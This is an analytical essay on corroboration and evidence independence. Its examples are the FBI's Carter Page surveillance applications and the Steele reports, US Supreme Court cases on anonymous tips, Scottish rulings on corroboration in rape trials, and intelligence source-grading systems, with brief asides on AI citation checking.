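The FBI introduced an accuracy check for surveillance applications, called the "Woods procedures", in April 2001, after finding errors in many of them. A case agent collects a supporting document for every factual assertion and checks the assertion against it. A supervisor then confirms that the file is complete, and a manager at headquarters swears that the application is true. The manager usually has no independent knowledge of the facts and relies on the agent's signature.

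If a fact comes from an informant, the agent needs to document only that the informant said it and that the application repeats it accurately. Consider these two statements:

- Steele reported that Page met Sechin.
- Page met Sechin.

A copy of Report 94 is enough to verify the first statement, but it does little to verify the second. Steele only heard about the meeting, so his report is not the evidence root for it. The FBI could correctly mark the first statement "verified" without knowing anything more about whether Page and Sechin had met. The same limitation applies to software that checks whether a cited web page contains the claim an AI model attributes to it.

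The court knew how the FBI verified informants' claims and had not asked it to change the practice. The FBI was also supposed to tell the court how reliable the informant was, which mattered more here because nothing else supported the allegations. The FBI told the court that Steele's past reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". But the agent who handled Steele had said only that "some" of his information had been corroborated, and he never approved the stronger wording, although the rules required his approval. He told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that most of Steele's past reporting was uncorroborated and that prosecutors had never used it in court. The phrase referred mainly to the investigation of corruption in FIFA, football's world governing body, in which Steele had put the FBI in touch with someone who had information.

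The check also missed errors it should have caught. The FBI told the court that Page had given no specific details to refute press reports of his meetings with Sechin and Divyekin, but the supporting document in the file showed that he had denied meeting either man. The supervisor had compared each assertion with a passage the case agent had highlighted, without necessarily reading the rest of the document. This method can confirm that a supporting sentence exists, but it will miss a contradiction elsewhere in the document.

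An accurate statement can also mislead by omission. The FBI cited Page's contacts with a Russian intelligence officer as evidence that he was working for Russia. It didn't mention that he had been an approved "operational contact" for another American agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told that agency about the same officer. Such contacts are much less suspicious when a man reports them to his own government. Before the final renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email from the other agency so that it described Page as "not a source".

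The watchdog counted at least 17 significant errors or omissions across the four applications. The surveillance court questioned the reliability of the FBI's other applications in an order of 17 December 2019, which the ACLU's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2020) quotes.

### The Yahoo News article

On 23 September 2016, four days after the investigators received Steele's reports, Yahoo News published an article about an American intelligence inquiry into Page. The article cited "a well-placed Western intelligence source" for its statement that officials had received reports that Page had met Sechin and Divyekin. A reader of Report 94 could have thought that a journalist had found a second source who gave the same two names.

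The source was Steele. He was in Washington that week, and Fusion GPS had instructed him to brief reporters. The reporter who wrote the article later confirmed that his "Western intelligence source" was Steele, but said he had also spoken to a senior American law enforcement official. That official could have known that the government was investigating the alleged meetings without knowing whether they had happened. The article may therefore have had two independent sources for the investigation but only one for the meetings.

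Early drafts of the application correctly identified Steele as the probable source of the article. In the draft of 14 October, the FBI instead wrote that his business associate or the associate's law firm had probably given the information to the press, and that it did not believe Steele had done so directly. It based this on a claim that Steele had shared his research only with the associate and the FBI, but the document cited showed that he had also shared it with the State Department. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no evidence that anyone at the FBI had asked Steele about the article.

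However, the FBI did not present the article to the court as confirmation of Steele. Stuart Evans, the Justice Department lawyer who oversaw the office that drafted the application, said they had included it because it was favourable to Page, giving them a reason to report his denials and the campaign's attempts to distance itself from him. The FBI also told the court that the article's information generally matched Steele's research and had probably come from the people who commissioned that research. The FBI had misidentified the source but still traced the article to Steele's work, so the judge had no reason to count it as a separate source.

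The error mattered because it kept the judge from knowing that the FBI's informant was briefing the press for a client. According to Fox News' *DOJ inspector general's report on alleged FISA abuse finds FBI performance failures*, Steele's lawyers said the FBI had "never asked" him not to talk to the media. The inspector general also knew of no FBI instruction that Steele had violated by discussing his work for private clients. This defends Steele's conduct but not the FBI's statement to the court.

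Steele's material was already circulating by other routes. Members of Congress wrote to the FBI in August 2016 with information that appeared in his reports. In November and December the FBI received copies from a journalist, from Senator John McCain and from Bruce Ohr, a Justice Department lawyer. emptywheel's *The Various Channels via Which the Steele Reports Got Ingested by FBI* (2019) describes a spreadsheet that tracks the different sets. Each new copy showed how far the reports had spread but gave no further reason to believe them.

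### What the Primary Sub-source told the FBI

The FBI identified Steele's main informant and interviewed this person in January, March and May 2017. Until then, the FBI had known about Steele's network of sources mostly from Steele himself. The interviews gave it a second account of where the allegations came from, which differed from Steele's on important points.

Steele had attributed the "well-developed conspiracy" to "Source E", a close associate of Trump. He told the FBI that his Primary Sub-source had met this person two or three times. The Primary Sub-source denied ever meeting Source E and recalled one 10-to-15-minute phone call with someone who never gave a name. The caller had mentioned an "exchange of information" between Trump and the Kremlin and said there was "nothing bad about it". The Primary Sub-source could not recall any mention of WikiLeaks. If this account is right, the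 allegation that came closest to implicating Page in a conspiracy began with an unidentified caller who described something much more innocent.

The alleged meetings in Moscow also lost support. The Primary Sub-source denied telling Steele in July 2016 that Page had met Sechin. The Primary Sub-source believed the Divyekin story had come from another member of the network. That person told the FBI in August 2017 that the material attributed to them was exaggerated and that they did not recognise any of it as their own.

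The Primary Sub-source described the information as "word of mouth and hearsay", some of it from conversations with friends over beers. He or she thought Steele had made it sound too conclusive. Some of what Steele attributed to sources was his or the Primary Sub-source's own analysis. Steele had asked for corroboration after the election, and the Primary Sub-source had found "zero".

These interviews do not prove that Steele invented anything. His reports were notorious by 2017, so everyone involved had a motive to play down what they had said. The FBI's supervisory analyst thought the Primary Sub-source was "minimizing" some facts and would not vouch for the whole account. Steele's side argued, according to Good Morning America, that a private chance to respond would have put the statements in "a very different light". But whether Steele had exaggerated or his informant was backtracking,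 the FBI had learned that at least one person in the only chain behind the allegations was unreliable.

The FBI nevertheless left the allegations in the next two renewal applications. It told the court that it had interviewed the Primary Sub-source to "further corroborate" Steele's reporting and had found this person "truthful and cooperative". It did not mention the contradictions. If the Primary Sub-source was truthful, the court had less reason to believe Steele's version, but a judge who read the application would have concluded the opposite. In July 2018 Justice Department lawyers, who still did not know about the contradictions, cited the interview to the court as additional corroboration.

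### Does agreement on a theme support the allegation?

The FBI's defenders fairly point out that investigators collect raw, uncertain intelligence in order to test it, and that probable cause is a much lower standard than proof. Priestap said that his division never took Steele's information "at face value". The FBI told the court that neither Steele nor the Primary Sub-source had direct access to what they reported, and that Steele's client was probably looking for material to discredit Trump. These points are a reasonable defence of the decision to investigate the allegations but a weaker defence of the renewals, because by then the FBI had tested some of the reporting and did not tell the court what it had learned.

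Special Counsel John Durham criticised the investigation more broadly in 2023. His phrase "raw, unanalyzed and uncorroborated intelligence" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023) concerned the decision to open the investigation in July 2016. Steele's reports played no part in that decision. The FBI acted on a foreign government's report that another campaign adviser, George Papadopoulos, had spoken of a Russian offer to release damaging information about Clinton. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that this met the low threshold for a full investigation, but Durham suggested that the FBI should have begun with a preliminary one (Czopek, 2023).

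Durham also found that officials had "ignored or simply assessed away" evidence against collusion, according to Axios' *Special counsel Durham blasts FBI's Trump-Russia investigation* (2023). In September 2016, for example, Papadopoulos told an informant that he knew of nobody in the campaign who was working with Russia on the leaks. The investigators decided he had rehearsed this answer and did not report it to the court. A denial is weak evidence, since a guilty person would probably make one too, but the judge should have been able to weigh it.

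Steele's supporters also argue that other evidence confirmed his reporting. According to a column that National Review circulated, the Democratic congressman Adam Schiff claimed the FBI had given the court information from "multiple independent sources" that corroborated Steele. James Comey, the FBI's director, said that the heart of the reporting was a massive Russian effort to influence the election, which did take place, and that the intelligence agencies had learned of it entirely separately.

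This agreement does bear on the allegations against Page, because he could not have helped with a Russian operation that did not exist. Suppose an investigator gives a 60% probability to Russian interference and, if there was interference, a 5% probability that Page was an intermediary. The overall probability that he was one is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. If the investigator becomes certain of the interference, that probability rises to 5%. But the same calculation applies to any other adviser who started with the same 5%, so it gives no reason to single out Page. The FBI also had much of its evidence of interference before it received Steele's reports, so it could not count that evidence again when Steele's reports matched it.

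The agreement could still make Steele's network more credible if his sources knew about the operation before other people did. Report 80 dates from 20 June 2016, about a month before WikiLeaks published the Democrats' emails, so its description of Russian help to Trump is some evidence that they did. Report 102 is much weaker evidence, because by 10 August anyone who followed the news could have described the leak and its likely purpose.

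Officials also gave weight to the match between Steele's reports and the foreign government's information about Papadopoulos, which they regarded as independent of the reports. By early October, investigators had learned that the person they believed to be Source E had been in "sustained" contact with Papadopoulos since at least August. That was a reason to look for a connection before calling the information independent, though it doesn't show that either man supplied the other's information, and Papadopoulos had made his remark in May. Even if the information was independent, Papadopoulos had spoken of a Russian offer to the campaign, not of anything Page had done.

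In December 2016 the intelligence agencies had to decide where to put Steele's material in their joint assessment of Russian interference. Andrew McCabe, the FBI's deputy director, wanted it in the main text, partly because it was consistent with other information. The CIA objected that nobody had vetted it properly, and an FBI official recalled that the CIA saw it as "internet rumor". The agencies summarized it briefly in an appendix, noted that there was "only limited corroboration", and based none of their conclusions on it.

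## Police tips and criminal trials: what the corroborated detail must show

Police who receive a tip can usually confirm where a suspect lives, what car he drives and where he is going. They can't confirm what is in his pockets or the trunk of his car without searching, and American courts often have to decide whether the confirmed details justified the search. To get a search warrant, police need probable cause, which means a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. The FBI needed a version of probable cause to monitor Carter Page. To stop someone briefly, police need only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard.

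### The letter about Lance and Sue Gates

On 3 May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, a suburb of Chicago, received an anonymous letter about a married couple, Lance and Sue Gates. The writer said they sold drugs for a living and had over $100,000 worth in their basement. The writer also said Sue would drive to Florida that day, leave the car there for somebody to load with drugs, and fly home. Lance would fly down a few days later and drive the car back.

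The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) lists what the police confirmed after receiving a tip. A detective found the address of Lance Gates and his wife and learned that an "L. Gates" had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for 5 May. Federal agents watched Lance arrive and go to a motel room registered in his wife's name. At seven the next morning, he and a woman drove north in a car with his licence plates. A judge issued a warrant on this evidence, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk when the couple got home.

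The Illinois courts excluded the drugs from the trial because the police had confirmed only innocent activity. They applied a test from earlier Supreme Court decisions that required a tip to establish separately its "veracity", meaning that the informant was honest or the report reliable, and its "basis of knowledge", meaning that the informant had a reliable way of knowing. Even an honest informant could fail the second requirement, for example by repeating a false rumour. The Supreme Court reversed the decision and held that strength on one requirement could make up for weakness on the other. In dissent, Justice William Brennan argued that the two should stay separate because confirmed details may show that an informant is honest without showing how he learned of the crime.

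The majority reasoned that an informant whose details check out on some points "is more probably right about other facts". It took these words from Justice Byron White's separate opinion in *Spinelli v. United States*, a 1969 U.S. Supreme Court case, where White set out the argument in order to question it. He was discussing *Draper v. United States* (1959), in which an informant said that a man would arrive in Denver by train with heroin, described his clothes and said he would walk fast. Officers arrested a man who matched the description.

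White pointed out that nobody would arrest a person just for getting off that train in those clothes. The clothes had no connection with heroin, so they could support the accusation only by showing that the informant was reliable. He then described an informant who accurately describes Apartment 201 and says there is gambling equipment in Apartment 607. Being right about the first apartment hardly makes the informant more believable about the second. In another example, the informant describes an apartment and says a locked safe there contains narcotics, and the manager confirms everything except the safe's contents. White doubted that this made the claim about narcotics much more believable, since the informant could have heard about the safe from someone else and guessed what was in it.

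White nevertheless voted to uphold the Gates warrant. The plan for a wife to drive to Florida and her husband to fly after her was unusual, so he thought someone who knew it probably had inside information. The majority agreed. It conceded that a talkative neighbour or a travel agent could have known the plan, but said that probable cause did not require certainty. It also thought the trip gave some direct support to the accusation, because Florida was a well-known source of drugs and Lance had stayed only one night.

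Justice John Paul Stevens objected that one of the predictions was wrong, because Sue was in Florida with her husband and had not flown home. This weakened the suggestion that one of them always stayed behind to guard the drugs in the basement, and made the trip look more ordinary. He wrote that many innocent people fly to Florida, meet a waiting spouse and drive off in the family car. The majority replied that informants need not be infallible. That is true, but this mistake mattered more than a wrong house number would have, because the travel plan was the main evidence of inside knowledge. The couple's 22-hour drive straight home was much more suspicious, but the judge did not know about it when he issued the warrant.

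### A motel and a bus stop

In April 1987 an anonymous caller told police in Montgomery, Alabama, that Vanessa White would leave a certain apartment at a particular time, get into a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken taillight and drive to Dobey's Motel. The caller said White would have about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case. Officers saw a woman leave the building with nothing in her hands and get into the car. They followed her for about four miles as she took the most direct route to the motel, and stopped her just before she reached it.

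In *Alabama v. White* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held, in what it called a "close case", that the officers had reasonable suspicion. Anyone could have described the parked car, but few people would have known where its driver was about to go. The majority thought that someone with access to her plans was also likely to know about her illegal activities. Stevens, dissenting again, wrote that neighbours often know when someone leaves for work and where they are going, but usually don't know what is in their briefcase. He added that White might have worked at the motel, and that anyone with a grudge against her could have made the same prediction.

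The evidence the officers found only partly matched the accusation. The attaché case was in the car but contained marijuana, and White had three milligrams of cocaine in her purse, about a ten-thousandth of an ounce.

Ten years later, in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court was more cautious. An anonymous caller had told Miami police that a young black man in a plaid shirt was at a certain bus stop and had a gun. Officers found three young black men there, one in a plaid shirt, and saw no sign of a weapon. They searched the man in the plaid shirt and found a gun. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its brief that police could rely on such a tip if they confirmed the observable facts and had no reason to think it unreliable.

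The Court disagreed. An accurate description helps police find the person the caller means to accuse, but it doesn't show that the caller knows about a hidden crime. The tip had to be reliable "in its assertion of illegality". The Court also qualified what it had said in *White*, noting that someone who knows a person's movements doesn't necessarily know whether that person is carrying anything illegal.

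### When confirmed details support an accusation

Confirmed details support an accusation in two steps. They make it more probable that the source is reliable, and a reliable source's accusation is more likely to be true. Both steps can be quantified.

Call a source reliable if it has a good way of knowing about the crime and reports honestly. Suppose 20% of anonymous tips come from reliable sources, whose accusations are true 80% of the time, and that the accusations of other sources are true 5% of the time. Assume also that once we know which kind of source we have, the details give no further evidence about the crime. Then

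P(accusation) = P(reliable) × 0.80 + P(unreliable) × 0.05.

Before police check the tip, this gives 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 20%. The table shows how that figure changes after they confirm one detail.

| Confirmed detail | Chance a reliable source gets it right | Chance an unreliable source gets it right | Source is reliable | Accusation is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the suspect is wearing | 95% | 90% | 21% | 21% |
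| A trip that neighbours know about | 90% | 50% | 31% | 28% |
| A plan that only participants know | 90% | 10% | 69% | 57% |

The likelihood ratio for the secret plan is 0.90/0.10, or 9. This raises the odds that the source is reliable from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%, and makes the accusation more likely than not. The ratio for the clothes is only 1.06, because a malicious caller who can see the suspect will also describe the clothes correctly.

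The tip in *J.L.* belongs in the first row. The judges in *White* in effect disagreed about whether White's trip belonged in the second or third row. The majority thought few people would know her plans, while Stevens thought her neighbours might. *Gates* raises the same question, though the couple's plan was stranger and so harder for an outsider to guess.

As with the Prague trip, more details of the same kind add little, since a neighbour who knows when White leaves probably also knows which car she drives. In this example, the probability that the accusation is true can't exceed 80%, however many details check out, because even reliable sources are sometimes wrong about crimes.

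It is better to check whether a source's earlier accusations were correct. In a separate opinion in *J.L.*, Justice Anthony Kennedy imagined an unnamed caller with a recognisable voice who correctly reports crimes on two successive nights. Police would have some reason to believe the same caller on the third night. The earlier reports are direct evidence of the caller's accuracy about crimes, while a correct description of a suspect's shirt is evidence only that the caller has seen the shirt.

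The reported cases can't show how often anonymous tips are right. The police found something illegal in *Gates*, *White* and *J.L.*, but defendants have a reason to ask a court to exclude evidence only when the police have found some. If police search an innocent person and find nothing, there is usually no trial. Kennedy noted that Florida had provided no data on how reliable anonymous tips were.

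The legal standard also affects how far these decisions apply elsewhere. A court that accepts a 28% chance of drugs as grounds for stopping a car is allowing the police to look for direct evidence, not finding that the driver has drugs. A retrieval agent can similarly make reasonable use of confirmed details to decide which allegation to investigate next, but it would be wrong to report the allegation as established.

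### The truck on Highway 1

In August 2008 a 911 caller in California reported that a silver Ford pickup had run her off Highway 1, and gave its licence number. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Prado Navarette v. California*, an officer passed the truck at 4:00 p.m. and stopped it about five minutes later, having seen no bad driving. The Court held, five to four, that the call gave him reasonable suspicion of drunk driving.

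The U.S. Supreme Court majority trusted the call mainly for two reasons. First, the caller "necessarily claimed eyewitness knowledge" by reporting being run off the road. Second, the officer met the truck roughly 19 miles south of the reported place about 18 minutes after the call, which suggested that the caller had telephoned soon after the incident and had little time to invent a story. The majority also thought the risk of being traced would discourage false calls.

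Writing for the four dissenters in *Prado Navarette v. California*, Scalia (2014) argued that everyone who saw the truck knew what it looked like and which way it was going, and that anyone who wanted the police to stop it would have to give that information. He thought the caller's claim to be an eyewitness did not make the tip more reliable either, because that claim itself needed support. He also thought she had plenty of time to embellish, since she had to note the plate number, stop her car and dial.

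Scalia was right about the truck's position. If the caller had seen the truck and made up the rest, the officer would have found it in the same place. The timing is slightly better evidence because it makes a story invented at leisure less likely, but the caller could still have invented one on the spot.

Even if the truck forced the caller off the road, the police still had to infer that its driver was drunk. He might have been distracted, or avoiding an animal. Scalia guessed that drunk drivers commit only 0.1% of careless or reckless traffic violations, and said the share would have to be something like one in ten, or at least one in twenty, to justify the stop. He admitted he had no basis for the 0.1%, but the majority had not given a figure.

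The officers then followed the truck for five minutes and saw no driving errors. Suppose the call had given them a 10% probability that the driver was drunk, and that a drunk driver has a 40% chance of driving faultlessly for that long, against 95% for a sober one. The likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, which reduces the probability to about 4.5%. The majority replied that a drunk driver may take more care when he sees a police car behind him. If so, the ratio is closer to 1 and the faultless driving is weaker evidence that he was sober, but it still doesn't support the accusation.

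The majority also warned that giving a drunk driver a second chance "could have disastrous consequences" (quoted in Indiana Courts, 2014). When waiting is dangerous, police have a reason to act on weaker evidence, but the danger does not make the evidence any stronger.

### Corroboration in Scottish trials

In Scotland, a court cannot convict on the testimony of a single witness. The supporting evidence can come from another eyewitness, or from circumstances that another witness describes. The High Court of Justiciary's *Reference by His Majesty's Advocate against CLB* (2023) shows that judges have disagreed for more than a century about what needs this support. In 1893 a senior judge said that one witness could prove any fact, although not the whole case. In a decision reported in 1910, the same judge said that every crucial fact needed corroboration. In 1957 the court said that no single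 test would settle every case.

The stricter version guards against the error in the Prague example. If only "the case" needs a second source, a prosecutor could in principle corroborate the surrounding circumstances and leave the crime to one witness. *Statement on Lord Advocate references to the Court of Appeal*, from Scotland's prosecution service (COPFS), lists three things that need two sources in a rape case: the identity of the attacker, the physical act and the lack of consent. The accused's state of mind doesn't need its own corroboration, because a jury can infer it from what happened.

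Rape cases are especially difficult because usually nobody else was present. Often the only other evidence is that the complainer (the Scottish term for the person who alleges the crime) was visibly distressed afterwards or told someone soon after. In 1997 the High Court ruled that distress could corroborate a complainer's lack of consent, but not her account of what the accused had done to her.

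The 2023 case came from a trial in Aberdeen. The complainer said that a man had raped her in his flat while her boyfriend was out. The boyfriend said he had been away for about 15 minutes, and that when he came back the man opened the door slightly and seemed to be naked. The complainer then came out, crying and screaming. Another witness heard her say that someone had raped her and saw her point towards the man's door. The man had told the police there was no sexual contact.

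The trial judge followed the 1997 ruling and told the jury that distress alone could not corroborate penetration. He also said that her statements to others could not corroborate her testimony. The jury acquitted the man with a verdict of "not proven". The Lord Advocate, who heads the prosecution service, then asked the High Court to reconsider the law. Such a reference can't reverse an acquittal, as the Law Society of Scotland's *Lord Advocate's Reference No 1 of 2023* explains.

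Seven judges overruled the 1997 decision. According to the High Court of Justiciary's *References by His Majesty's Advocate against PG and JM* (2024), they held that another witness's description of the complainer's distress soon after the event can corroborate her whole account of rape, including penetration. A statement she made soon afterwards can also corroborate her testimony if it accompanied the distress.

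In the 2024 case, nine judges went further, ruling that a prompt statement to another person can corroborate the complainer's account even if she showed no distress, according to Scottish Legal News' *Sexual offences*. Lord Carloway, who presided, wrote that such a statement could prove both the crime and "the identity of the perpetrator", The Herald reported.

### Whether distress and early statements are independent

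If a friend testifies that the complainer named her attacker, the friend's evidence about the attack comes from the complainer. The complainer's testimony and her earlier statement therefore have the same source. But the friend has separate evidence that the complainer was crying and said these words at that time. Rape Crisis Scotland's *Landmark judgment on corroboration in sexual offence cases* describes the 2023 ruling in similar terms, with the distress and the statement together counting as "real evidence" when another person reports them.

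The distress is therefore a component fact with an independent source. To estimate how strongly it supports the allegation, suppose that half of people who have just suffered a rape show distress that others notice, and that 5% of people whose account is false show equally convincing distress. Seeing the distress then multiplies the odds that the account is true by ten. Not seeing it multiplies them by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, so its absence is much weaker evidence against the account. The High Court also stressed that people react in many ways and that nobody should expect a complainer to be visibly upset.

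The 1997 rule had some logic, since a person might be equally distressed after a rape and after an assault without penetration, so distress does little to show which happened. But the complainer has already testified to penetration, and the 2023 ruling allows the argument that her distress makes her more believable as a witness. This is the same argument as in *Gates*. Distress supports it better than a description of someone's shirt does, because distress is harder to produce if nothing happened. But it helps most when the only serious alternative is that she invented the attack.

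A prompt statement is good evidence against later invention but poor evidence against an original mistake or lie. In the Aberdeen case, the complainer's recorded police interview took place about six months after the event. What she had said within minutes could not have resulted from six months of fading memory or conversations with other people. However, someone who wrongly identified her attacker would probably have made the same mistake five minutes after the attack, and someone who had already decided to lie could have lied to a friend as easily as to the police. The 2024 ruling is therefore harder to justify than the 2023 one, particularly on identity. One of the nine judges warned that it effectively removed the need to corroborate who committed the crime.

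Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Fraser (2023), in *Criminal court*, argued that the 2023 decision applied principles that courts already used in other criminal cases. The High Court complained that earlier rulings had made it harder for prosecutors to meet the formal requirements and for judges to direct juries. Barclay, in *Corroboration case is Lord Carloway's magnum opus*, saw the 2024 decision as the culmination of several that narrowed the rule, and noted that Carloway had called for its abolition in 2011. If the rule is meant to prevent convictions that depend on one person's word, accepting that person's earlier words as the second source comes close to abolishing it. But keeping the old rule would leave some true accusations impossible to prove, however credible the complainer was.

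The Aberdeen trial also had evidence that didn't depend on the complainer's honesty. Her boyfriend said he had seen the man apparently undressed after a short absence, which was hard to reconcile with the man's claim that nothing sexual had happened. The trial judge criticised the prosecutor for concentrating on the complainer's distress instead of this evidence. Her distress supported the allegation that she hadn't consented, which the boyfriend's observation did not, so the two together covered more of the allegation than either could alone.

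The value of distress and early statements also depends on how soon they follow the event. After a long delay, distress can have many other causes, and a statement is no longer good evidence that the account wasn't invented later. In the High Court of Justiciary's *Appeal against conviction by Peter McGuiness against HMA* (2025), the defence had objected at trial that a disclosure and the accompanying distress came too long after the alleged offence. The trial judge let the jury hear both and decide how much weight to give them.

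## Grading sources, reports and judgements in intelligence work

An intelligence report goes to many readers who never met the source, some of them in other countries, and each has to decide how far to trust it. NATO members therefore label the information they pass on with a letter that rates the source and a digit that rates the information, under a system known as the Admiralty scale.

| Letter | Source reliability | Digit | Information credibility |
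|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

An officer gives an F to someone who has never reported before, and a 6 to information that the officer has nothing to compare with. Neither is the worst grade. Someone with a record of being wrong, for example, gets an E.

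The letter depends mainly on the source's honesty, competence and past record, and the digit depends on how the information compares with everything else known about the subject. NATO requires officers to judge the two separately. A trusted source can pass on a wild rumour (A5), and a habitual liar can report something that other people have confirmed (E1).

### What a grade of 1 requires

Under NATO's definition, an officer can call information "confirmed by other sources" only if it certainly comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject. If the officer can't guarantee this, the best grade possible is a 2, however many earlier reports agree. This test is close to asking whether the reports have separate evidence roots, and it rightly requires the officer to establish independence rather than assume it.

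The weak point is the word "source", which can mean either the sender of a report or the origin of its information. In the Niger affair, the French and Italian governments were different sources in the first sense, but both relied on the same forged documents. An officer using that sense would have given the uranium claim a 1, while an officer using the second would have had to ask the French how they knew.

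The digits 3, 4 and 5 depend instead on what people already believe about the subject. A 3 means that the information fits those beliefs, while a 4 or 5 means that it conflicts with them. So a report from the only witness to something unexpected gets a poor digit even if it is right. An officer who wrongly believes that a country is hiding weapons will also find reports of hidden weapons plausible and denials doubtful.

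### Grading the Prague informant

Suppose the informant in the Prague case tells his story to an intelligence officer. He has never reported before, so she rates him F. The digit she should then choose depends on the statement.

She starts with the hotel stay. The guest register confirms it, and the hotel clerk did not get his information from the informant, so the stay gets a 1. The deposit also gets a 1, because the official declared it himself.

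Four news articles mention the payment, but all of them copied it from the informant, so she can't give it a 1. She can't give it a 2 either, because there are no earlier reports of bribes. It doesn't conflict with anything she knows about the official, and the deposit fits it loosely, so she gives it a 3. The hotel stay is therefore graded F1 and the payment F3.

If her form has space for only one grade, F1 would be correct for most of the informant's statements but wrong for the important one, the accusation. A compromise grade of F2 would be wrong for nearly all of them. She should either split the report into separately graded statements or grade only the accusation.

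Suppose the informant later reports three other bribes and investigators confirm all three. The officer might raise him to a B, which makes the payment B3. That is a real improvement, since he has shown that he knows about bribes, but the digit stays at 3 because nobody else has confirmed this payment. If he had instead been right about three hotel stays, a careless officer might give him the same B, and a reader in another agency could not tell the difference, because the letter summarises a source's record without showing what the source was right about.

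### A conclusion has no grade of its own

The grades apply to individual reports, but analysts usually draw conclusions from several reports together. For example, three unconnected sources might each provide a new report graded B1. The first report is that the official stayed at the hotel, the second that the courier set out that morning with an envelope of cash, and the third that the official deposited cash a week later. An analyst who reads them together concludes that the courier paid the official.

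None of the three sources reported a payment, so none of the three grades applies to it. The scales have no rule for grading an inference. If the analyst writes "B1" beside the conclusion, or just calls it "well confirmed", they are applying a grade given to the component facts to a claim that no source made.

Conversely, a conclusion can deserve more trust than any report behind it. Suppose three strangers each say they saw the official take the money, and each report is graded F3. Assume that each report is three times as likely if the payment happened as if it didn't, and that the witnesses' errors are independent. Starting from a probability of 5%, the three reports raise the odds from 1/19 to 27/19, a probability of 59%. If two of the strangers had only heard the story from the third, the odds would rise to just 3/19, or 14%. The reports might carry the same grades in both cases, so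 an analyst who sees only the grades can't tell which probability applies.

### Whether officers keep the two ratings apart

Researchers began testing the scales in the 1960s. Baker and colleagues (1968) found that officers' ratings of reliability and credibility were strongly correlated, although they were supposed to judge the two separately. Samet (1975) found that officers gave more weight to a report's credibility than to the reliability of its source when they used both ratings to decide how likely the report was to be true.

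Good sources should send more true information than bad ones, so even perfect raters would often put an A beside a 1 and an E beside a 5. A correlation between the letter and the digit therefore doesn't prove that officers are making a mistake. To test whether the letter influences the digit, a researcher could give two groups of officers the same message and background information, change only the description of the source, and see whether the digit changes too.

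The harm comes from counting the source's record twice. Suppose the Prague informant's record should multiply the odds of the payment by 4, and the fit with other information should multiply them by 2. Together they multiply the odds by 8, which raises a 5% probability to 30%. But if the officer already allowed for the informant's good record when choosing the digit, the digit alone reflects the full factor of 8. A reader who believes the two ratings are separate then multiplies by another 4 for the letter, which makes the total factor 32 and the probability 63%.

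Irwin and Mandel, who study how intelligence officers evaluate information, criticised the scales in 2019 for their imprecise criteria. The scales don't specify how often a "usually reliable" source has to be right. One officer might take the phrase to mean 60% of the time and another 90%, but a reader sees a B in both cases.

B2 is reportedly the most common grade. They suggested that it is a "sweet spot" for an officer who may have to answer for the rating later, because it presents the information as valuable without sounding overconfident. If this is right, the grade partly reflects how the officer wants to look. And if most reports are B2, the grade gives an analyst little help in choosing between them.

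More recently, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts to rate the accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and usefulness of information that varied in source reliability and credibility. It makes sense to rate these qualities separately. The hotel register in the Prague case, for example, is accurate and trustworthy but not very informative about a bribe, and neither half of an Admiralty grade has a place to record that.

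### Replacing the scales, or keeping them

One response is to change the procedure so that it fits how officers already think. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) makes the message's credibility the main rating, which the officer then adjusts for the source's reliability. The method adapts dynamic belief revision, a branch of logic concerned with how beliefs should change when new information arrives. It produces a single rating that already accounts for the source, so readers don't have to combine two ratings themselves.

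This should reduce double counting, but that officers already give credibility more weight is not a good reason to do the same, because they might be wrong. A message that fits everyone's expectations may be credible only because whoever invented it knew those expectations. In that case, the source deserves more attention than the message.

A simpler system would replace the grades with a probability that the statement is true, along with the reasons for it. Analysts could check the probabilities against what happened later, which is hard to do with "possibly true". If an officer gives 200 statements a probability of 70% and only 90 turn out to be true, the officer is overconfident. But a probability alone would not show whether the doubt concerns the source or the content, and officers would have to give one even when they had no basis for it.

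There is a reasonable case for keeping the letter and the digit. They are short, and allies who speak different languages can read them. They also suit the division of work, since the officer who meets the source knows the source's history, while an analyst elsewhere may know more about the subject. If a source turns out to be a fabricator, an agency can change the letter on all of that source's reports without reconsidering what other people said. To do so, the agency has to know which reports came from that source, which was part of the trouble with the discredited Iraqi major.

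Most of this argument supports having two fields, and it would still hold if they were better defined. An agency could keep the letter, state what it refers to ("right about 8 of 10 earlier reports of bribes"), and replace the digit with a probability and a list of evidence roots. Neither field would cover the conclusion an analyst draws from several reports, which American agencies address in separate rules.

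### What American analysts must disclose about sources

The failures over Iraq's weapons led Congress to demand common standards for intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, set them out in Directive 203 on analysis and Directive 206 on sourcing. Both first appeared in 2007, and their current texts date from January 2015. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved a further revision of Directive 203 in June 2023, which requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive training in the standards every year. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page notes that the office is reviewing its policies to see that they comply with "Executive direction".

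ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever a judgement, an estimate, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on a source. The endnote should point to the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. If a reader who opens the source wouldn't see why it matters, the analyst must explain. Many web citations would fail this last requirement because they lead to a long page that is merely on the same subject.

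Analysts must also keep evidence separate from background reading. They may list works that give context, but only after the endnotes and with a reason for each, and not just to show how much they read. An AI-written answer with forty links often mixes evidence with background, so a reader can't tell which links the conclusion depends on.

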